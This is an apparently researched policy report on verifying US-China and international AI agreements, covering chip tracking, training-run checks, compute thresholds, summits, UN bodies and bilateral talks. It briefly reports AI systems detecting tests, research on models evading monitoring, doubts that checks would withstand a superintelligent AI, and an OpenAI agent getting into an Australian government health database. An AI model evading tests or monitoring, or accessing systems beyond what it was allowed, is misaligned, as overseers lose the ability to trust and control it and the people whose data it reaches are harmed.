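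In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) review the possible methods for collecting this evidence. They assume a state that would spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and perhaps billions more on hiding it. They aim to make cheating far slower or more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a four-month run would take over 33 years. Both work for MIRI, which wants a halt, so they have some reason to hope that verification is possible.

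### Missiles and germs

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted close inspection of each other's weapons under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. They agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and visited bases at short notice. American inspectors also spent 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They watched the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, so the factories could keep most of their secrets. The inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty.

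The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories.

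AI has features of both cases. A data centre with 100,000 chips is large and uses a lot of power, so inspectors could watch it much as they watched Votkinsk. A rack of chips used by a few researchers is more like a biology laboratory, where the same equipment can serve permitted and forbidden work and little is visible from outside.

The table compares the main methods. Any figure in years is Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimate of how long that method would take to prepare.

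| Method | What it can show | Time to prepare | What the inspected side gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, site visits and cameras | How many declared chips there are, and where | Under a year | Access to data centres; the size of its chip stock |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years | Very little |
| Satellites | Large data centres | Ready | Nothing that isn't visible from above |
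| Electricity records | Large, steady users of power | Ready if utilities cooperate | Data about its industry in general |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That a group can't usefully join a large training run | Under a year | Physical access and some efficiency, but no code |
| Partial re-running | That a declared training run took place | 1–5 years | Code, data and models, unless the checking site is secure |
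| Secure devices beside chips | What each chip is doing | 2–5 years | Access to the hardware; few secrets if the device is sound |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Ready | Control over what its staff reveal |
| Intelligence services | Hidden sites, purchases and hiring | Ready | Whatever the spies find |

### Finding the chips

Each government would start by declaring its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed. This would take no new technology, but it would mean letting foreign inspectors into some of each country's most valuable buildings.

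New chips are fairly easy to follow, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but not the last million or so.

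A chip could also help to show where it is. Servers in known places would send it signals and time the replies. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal travels both ways. The method reveals little else, but it works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States could test such checks while enforcing its export controls and later use them in an international agreement.

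Undeclared data centres are the hardest part of checking compliance. Large ones are recognisable in satellite images by their cooling equipment, but small ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but none of the smaller ones. The table below combines their findings with the amount of training each site could do, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

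| Size in Nvidia H100 chips | Power | Operations in four months | Chance of finding it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 10²⁷ | Very good; hard to hide even on purpose |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10²⁶ | Good, unless the owner is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10²⁵ | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10²⁴ | Almost none; it fits in a 12-metre container |

Intelligence agencies may do better than this, since the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study of public images. Still, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared likewise focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding hidden ones. That focus is understandable, because more of the methods for it exist, but a state that meant to cheat would presumably use undeclared chips.

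### Finding out what the chips are doing

The simplest way to show that chips aren't being used to break the rules is to turn them off, which inspectors can confirm by checking the power supply. But businesses and hospitals use AI every day, so an agreement would have to let most chips keep running. Inspectors would then need to tell whether a chip is being used to answer a customer's question or to train a new model, although both consist of the same basic arithmetic. They could read the code, which requires no new technology but exposes the developer's most valuable secrets.

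A less intrusive method is to make large training runs impractical. Training a big model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a few dozen or a few hundred are enough to run a finished one. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the best options if governments need a method soon. However, the slow connections would hamper services that handle images or video, and the method could stop working if developers got better at training over them.

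Partial re-running tests whether a developer has told the truth about a training run. The developer records the data, settings and random numbers it used, and saves copies of the model along the way. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run, repeat each one from its saved starting point, and see whether they get the same result. If a tenth of the stretches were falsely reported and every false one failed the test, checking 30 at random would catch at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰).

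The inspectors would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the model, which may be harder to arrange than the test itself. They would also have to show that the chips had done nothing else, by adding up all the work they had verified and comparing it with the most the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that reports a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The developer has done nothing wrong, but the difference is five times the amount of training that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Inspectors who accepted gaps of this size could miss a serious violation.

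A small secure computer beside each chip could monitor the chip's work directly or control which other chips it exchanged data with. A sealed case would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart expected one version, which could go on existing chips, to take less than two years to design and test. Each country would have to be sure that the other hadn't built in a secret way around the controls. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence from a cluster's network traffic without a processor that both sides trust, but doesn't deal with undeclared chips. Because each method has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of checks, on the chips, outside them and among the staff.

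### Models, research and people

Inspectors who test a model need to know that it's the same one the developer uses. Secure hardware could confirm this by comparing the tested model with the one in use, without showing the weights to the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a major state. Interpreting the results is harder, since the best models can often detect tests.

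Research leaves less physical evidence than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden work. Known AI companies could let automated tools screen their code and report only possible violations. They could also accept full-time auditors, like the inspectors who have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

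Spies and whistleblowers are more likely to expose secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for AI, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at the sites they visit, and an AI agreement could give its inspectors the same right.

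These methods would probably work better in the United States than in China. An engineer in a Chinese military laboratory who spoke to foreign inspectors would risk far more than an employee of a Californian company. The Soviet germ programme shows how long a determined state can keep thousands of people quiet. Scher acknowledges that a government that installed monitoring software on every AI researcher's computer could use it to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

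### Why compute limits age

Inspectors also need a definition of a violation. Most proposals use training compute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/6^*t* after *t* years. It will take 10²⁵ when 6^*t* = 10, so

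*t* = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

A ban on training above 10²⁶ operations could block a dangerous model today but allow an equally capable one 15 months later, because training it would take fewer operations. The data centre needed to train such a model in four months would shrink over that time from 10,000 chips, which satellites can usually find, to 1,000, which they usually can't. After another 15 months, the data centre would fit in a shipping container.

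The true rate could be slower or much faster. At the threefold annual improvement that MIRI's draft treaty cites, a tenfold fall would take 25 months. At the 60-fold rate that MIRI later thought possible, it would take less than seven months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that "loss", which measures a model's errors in predicting unseen text after the first stage of training, has fallen about seven times faster for OpenAI's models since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This gives no reason to expect efficiency gains to slow down, but it doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster, because larger training runs can also reduce loss and progress on other measures of ability hasn't sped up as much.

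On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models set new records for ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations and require a licence above 10²⁵. Both would have allowed all of these Claude models with a licence.

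In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models might not include the strongest ones, such as Claude Fable and Mythos. Nesov guessed that the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if newer methods cut this to a third, a cheater would need 10²⁶ operations to match it. Nesov has a point about the wording, but the numbers are an outsider's estimates. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, inspectors would also have only about 15 months before it reached 10²⁵.

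### Could the limits keep up?

Governments could lower the limit as training improves. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the lower limit would affect the company more than most competitors because Anthropic trains more efficiently.

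Yet the lower limit offsets only about 15 months of progress in training efficiency. If the limit kept falling sixfold a year, it would reach about 5 × 10²² operations after three years (10²⁵/6³). Five chips could do that much work in four months, and inspectors couldn't realistically find every group of five chips in the world. A falling limit will therefore work for long only if governments also slow research that makes training more efficient.

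Limits on research would be difficult to enforce for a similar reason. Scher cites a study of the advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on bigger clusters. Inspectors could catch a forbidden method when someone tried to use it on a registered cluster.

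Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and the rate of improvement slowed in proportion, efficiency would improve by about 20% a year (6^0.1 ≈ 1.2), and a tenfold gain would take nearly 13 years instead of 15 months. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the researchers who carried on might be among the best.

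AI that does research makes even that calculation doubtful, because a secret project could copy its AI researchers instead of recruiting people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. But according to Scher, governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than people without violating anyone's privacy.

Another approach is to measure the finished model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other proposals, partly because a company could build a very capable model that still had a high loss.

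Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which carries safety risks of its own.

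Kaplan would combine tests of what a model can do with tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and would also measure how much AI contributes to building its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such measurements. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety work. These measures suit companies that give outsiders access. They are much weaker between rival states, because a government could let inspectors test every declared model while keeping its best one secret.

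### Ready soon or already too late?

Optimists think governments could start checking compliance with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that many agreements would be verifiable even if governments needed them very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that tracking new chips and controlling declared ones will remain possible as the limits fall, and inspectors could shut down a data centre as a last resort.

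Checking compliance depends on governments granting each other access and then using it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze such legal and political obstacles or how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

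Pessimists worry mainly about time. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure devices would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. After three years of sixfold annual improvement, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 5 × 10²³, half the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. Preparation has also been slow to start. Two years after Scher and Thiergart made their estimates, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* still classed location checks based on signal delay as "novel". Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI will speed up its own development and that chips will spread beyond the few suppliers inspectors can watch. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that their methods would withstand a superintelligent AI that tried to defeat them.

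Who is right depends partly on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If the United States and China mainly want to know that the other isn't racing far ahead, registers, inspectors and satellites could give them reasonable confidence after about a year of serious work. A large secret lead would be difficult to build, because 1,000 hidden chips have only a hundredth of the computing power of a data centre with 100,000. Hidden chips could still matter if one side had much better training methods.

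A halt to superintelligence is much harder to verify, because it has to stop every small group everywhere, perhaps for decades. Another reader of backslashN's post concluded that secret projects would be easier to carry out than one plan for a pause assumed, so the pause couldn't last as long. Inspectors could probably enforce a halt against large projects for the first year or two. After that, the halt would increasingly depend on limits on research, which governments have never tried to enforce on this scale.

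## What have the UN, the summits and other countries done?

No international body can inspect an AI company's data centre or stop the company from training a model. Governments have discussed AI in a growing number of forums since 2023, but these have produced only one treaty, which isn't in force yet.

| Forum | Its task | Who takes part | Does it bind anyone? | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
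| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Agree on the dangers of frontier AI | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | A declaration; an international scientific report |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Turn those concerns into commitments | Largely the same countries, and leading companies | No | Safety promises from 16 companies |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Widen the agenda to jobs, energy and public benefit | About 60 signatories, including China; the US and UK refused | No | A declaration |
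| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Spread AI's benefits to poorer countries | More than 80 signatories, including the US and China | No | A declaration; voluntary projects |
| G7 Hiroshima process, since 2023 | Set common standards for developers | The G7 and supporting countries, without China | No | A code of conduct; companies' reports on how they follow it |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Protect human rights and democracy | 21 signatories, including the US but not China | Yes, once in force | One ratification |
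| Network of AI safety institutes, since 2024 | Improve the testing of models | Ten founding members, including the US but not China | No | Shared methods and joint tests |
| UN scientific panel, since 2025 | Assess the evidence | 40 experts from every region | No | A first report in July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue, since 2025 | Discuss how to govern AI | Open to all 193 UN members | No | A summary by its co-chairs |

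### Four summits

The British government invited China to the Bletchley Park summit over the objections of some of its own politicians. Chinese and American officials signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed that many of the risks are "best addressed through international cooperation", a line that GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes. The signatories promised little beyond more meetings, but they backed a regular scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

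At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to define a level of risk they considered intolerable and to hold back any model they couldn't keep below it. Each company chose its own level, so the promise could be strict or require very little. The Chinese government attended but didn't sign the ministers' statement on severe risks, although the Chinese developer Zhipu was one of the 16 companies.

At the Paris summit, the French hosts gave more time to investment, jobs and energy. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to focus on security risks, economic disruption and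 keeping democracies ahead, a goal that would also help its business.

The next summit, in New Delhi, focused on access to AI instead. The United States signed the summit's declaration, but Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration imposed no obligations.

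The summit declarations gained signatories from Bletchley to New Delhi but focused less on catastrophe. The later summits included many more governments with more immediate problems than superintelligence, and the United States had changed its position on safety after the 2024 election. China's presence doesn't explain the shift, since China had signed the blunt language at Bletchley.

### Clubs of democracies

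Progress has slowed even in the G7, a smaller group of similar countries that ought to agree on more. Its Hiroshima process, launched in 2023, produced a code of conduct for AI developers within months, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now collects companies' reports on how they follow it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that officials updated the reporting rules in May 2026, but that the G7 leaders left the process out of their texts when they met at Évian in June. The leaders did call for chatbots that suit the age of the children using them. They also had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, which gave the companies more access to the leaders than most countries had.

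The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed only one ratification in October, by the European Union. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the Council's member states. The EU isn't a member state, so all three of those are still needed.

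Even in force, the treaty would do little about a race for superintelligence. It doesn't cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt work that protects national security. Each party also decides how to deal with private companies. The EU will rely on its own AI Act, Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was premature in celebrating that the AI Act "goes global", a remark Eunews reported when the treaty opened for signature in 2024.

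CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute belong to a network of similar government institutes, which started in 2024 and dropped the word "safety" from its name a year later. Werbach says the Trump administration has narrowed the institutes' work to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI do what its developers intend), two areas where it accepts that catastrophes could happen. The narrower scope leaves out bias and misinformation but keeps the subjects on which rival states most need common tests.

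China set up a counterpart institute in 2025 but isn't in the network. The members can still test Chinese open-weight models, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3, but not models that Chinese companies keep to themselves.

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss how to respond. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. According to Tanner and colleagues' description of the panel's first report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries have 10%.

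The panel warned that by the time evidence about a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. One of its own estimates dated quickly. The panel estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, but by November METR's estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This makes the panel easier for rival governments to accept, but leaves all the difficult decisions to the Dialogue.

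The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Delegations came from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging on four points, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

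- AI could do a lot for development, provided that governments weigh the risks and countries build skills of their own.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights and protect children throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these would limit what anyone may build, and the consultations before the meeting help explain why. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most others put safety first. Supporters of global coordination therefore can't assume that most UN members share their priorities.

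The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that the Dialogue's wide membership makes it legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the least ambitious members will accept. A club of democracies can write stricter rules, but they don't apply to China. Democratic leadership can therefore work without China's consent, whereas a limit on everybody's AI needs a forum that China will join. The United States complicates both approaches because it belongs to the clubs as well as the UN and now resists strict rules in either.

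The second Dialogue will meet in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and its mandate ends with that meeting unless the General Assembly extends it. The new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). That is harder than writing a summary, because the governments must accept the wording.

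The Security Council has more power than either new body, since its decisions can bind every UN member. On September 23, 2026, at France's request, it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese representatives took opposite positions on global governance. Either country can veto any resolution, so the Council can regulate frontier AI only if the two agree.

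### Why does the United States refuse global rules?

The United States used to lead on AI at the UN. In March 2024, under President Biden, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote. The United States also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention that September.

The Trump administration reversed course in Paris, and its objections have since grown broader. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The White House adviser whom Washington sent to the Geneva Dialogue spoke about adoption and economic growth. At the Security Council's meeting in September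 2026, Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump repeated the refusal himself on November 19, 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has him opposing "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) and Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) have him opposing "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. "Globalist" is more likely to be right, since two news agencies reported it and it fits what Kratsios had been saying. The difference matters because, if he opposes only globalist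 rules, he could still accept strict American ones.

The administration argues that regulation stifles innovation and that distant bureaucracies shouldn't control a technology Americans lead. It also believes that AI is a race somebody will win. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," Trump told reporters in July, in a remark that GCSP quotes. Werbach explains that if winning is what counts, privacy and bias matter in the rest of the policy only when they affect the result.

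The worry about innovation is a reasonable objection to a treaty that would cap training, but a poor reason to vote against a panel that makes no recommendations. The warning about "drift" is a better reason for that vote, because bodies that begin by collecting evidence sometimes end up setting rules, as happened in climate diplomacy. But the UN can't impose a treaty on a country that won't ratify it, and the United States has a veto in the Security Council, so it could have joined all of these talks without giving up control.

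The administration is also reluctant to impose rules at home. Under Trump's June 2026 order, developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. CAISI has agreements to test models from five leading developers. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, so the administration is unlikely to let an international agency license American companies.

Refusing also has a downside for Washington. Werbach expects China to gain influence in international organisations as the United States turns away from them, although those organisations may then matter less. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to coordinate with China on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He made no specific proposal, so the request committed him to nothing, but it made China look like the more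 responsible power.

### What could middle powers do?

Countries without a leading AI developer are still affected by what developers elsewhere build. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Middle powers also worry about losing access to the best models. Tanner and colleagues report that many governments in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact, wanted reassurance after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies to avoid being "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the giant cloud companies.

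One option for middle powers is to build AI together. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five would hold about 2.5% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Even so, a single gigafactory could perform about 10²⁷ operations in four months, over ten times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Middle powers can therefore afford the chips for a large training run. They would find it harder to match the leading companies' researchers, unpublished methods and computing power for experiments.

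A shared laboratory would make its members less dependent on the United States and China, and its staff could check other developers' safety claims. But it would also add a competitor, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually increases the risk. A middle-power project would therefore be safer if it concentrated on testing and useful applications instead of trying to reach superintelligence.

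Middle powers could also use their place in the chip supply chain. The most advanced machines from ASML in the Netherlands depend on German mirrors and lasers. Two of the three companies that make fast memory for AI chips are South Korean, and Japanese companies supply much of the equipment and chemicals that chip factories use. Withholding memory would hurt quickly because every new AI chip needs it, while withholding ASML's machines would take longer to matter because factories could keep using the ones they have.

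But the United States also has leverage over Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. ASML's machines contain American parts, and all three countries rely on American military protection. So far they have mostly used their position to support American controls on China. A threat against Washington would be believable only if several of them made it together and asked for something modest, such as inspections or a say in safety standards.

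Governments may find it easier to use access to their markets as leverage. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. No summit declaration has comparable force. But a company could keep its best model out of the EU, and the law largely doesn't cover models that developers use only internally. The EU is also wary of burdening its own industry, and in 2026 it delayed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

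A coalition could also start an agreement and press both great powers to join. GCSP, a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats, supports a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, in which states would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and a joint response to emergencies. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Canada championed, is a precedent. More than 160 countries joined, although the United States, China and Russia never did. The treaty made landmines disreputable and greatly reduced the trade in them. Since 2025, however, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left it because they fear Russia.

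The landmine treaty is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. Many of the countries that joined it gave up landmines they owned, but countries without frontier AI have little to give up. Their promises would matter mainly if they also agreed to deny models, memory chips or machines to anyone who broke the rules.

### Who gets to write the rules?

Developing countries object that both approaches leave them following rules that others write. The founding democracies would set the standards in Amodei's coalition, and the United States and China would set them under MIRI's draft treaty. The network of safety institutes started with only one African member, Kenya.

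Governments and campaigners from these countries said this bluntly in Geneva. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on promises governments had already made. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) summarises a meeting held the day after the Dialogue, where participants complained that inclusion in AI governance remained symbolic. Aneja and Gupta (2026) were more hopeful in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, calling the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other avenues for cooperation were closing.

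Limits on computing power make the objection more serious. If governments froze AI at today's level, the United States and China would keep about 90% of the computing power in the biggest AI systems. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason, arguing that the treaty permanently divided the world into countries that could have the bomb and countries that couldn't. A cap on the largest training runs would be fairer, since it would restrain American and Chinese companies long before it affected anyone in Nigeria or Peru.

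More votes for developing countries wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. They already have a majority in the General Assembly, but its resolutions don't bind the countries that build advanced AI. They could get more by supporting limits on advanced AI in exchange for computing power, training and a share of the benefits. China's proposed organisation already offers some training. Experts at a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought China had helped other countries more through its open-weight models than through diplomacy. An agreement that restricted those models would take away something poorer countries already use, so it would have to include a replacement.

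## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Otherwise they have mostly agreed to hold talks. None of this is in a treaty or limits what a company in either country may build.

| Meeting | What they agreed | Form | What each side announced |
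|---|---|---|---|
| Near San Francisco, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | Separate summaries of the leaders' meeting | Both announced the talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | Talks between officials, without a joint statement | Each side added complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate summaries of the leaders' meeting | Both announced it |
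| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a new dialogue on AI | A spoken understanding | The US Treasury Secretary announced it, and China confirmed it |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Separate written statements | Almost the same text, with different names for the technology |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, people must be involved in military decisions that use AI | A spoken understanding | China's summary mentions human control of AI but not military decisions |

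### From California to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold the first talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results "modest".

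The delegations were badly matched. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington wanted to manage particular dangers, while Beijing treated AI much as it had treated climate change, as a subject on which the two countries could show they were getting along.

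In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States did not have to change its position, since it had already adopted this rule in its 2022 nuclear policy. The statement covers only the final decision. AI could still analyse radar signals or recommend targets, and a president with ten minutes to respond might rely heavily on its advice. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and wants the two countries to look for red lines that both could accept.

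Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, called the Lima statement the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva channel ended after the US presidency changed, mainly because of how the channel was staffed, according to Asia Society. The two governments held no further official AI talks until September 2026, 28 months after the Geneva meeting.

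### A second start

The United States and China have agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Washington wanted to use President Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 to launch the dialogue, according to Fudan University, but China's foreign ministry wouldn't discuss the plans beforehand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement first, and Xinhua reported that the ministry confirmed it on May 19. Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, found the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

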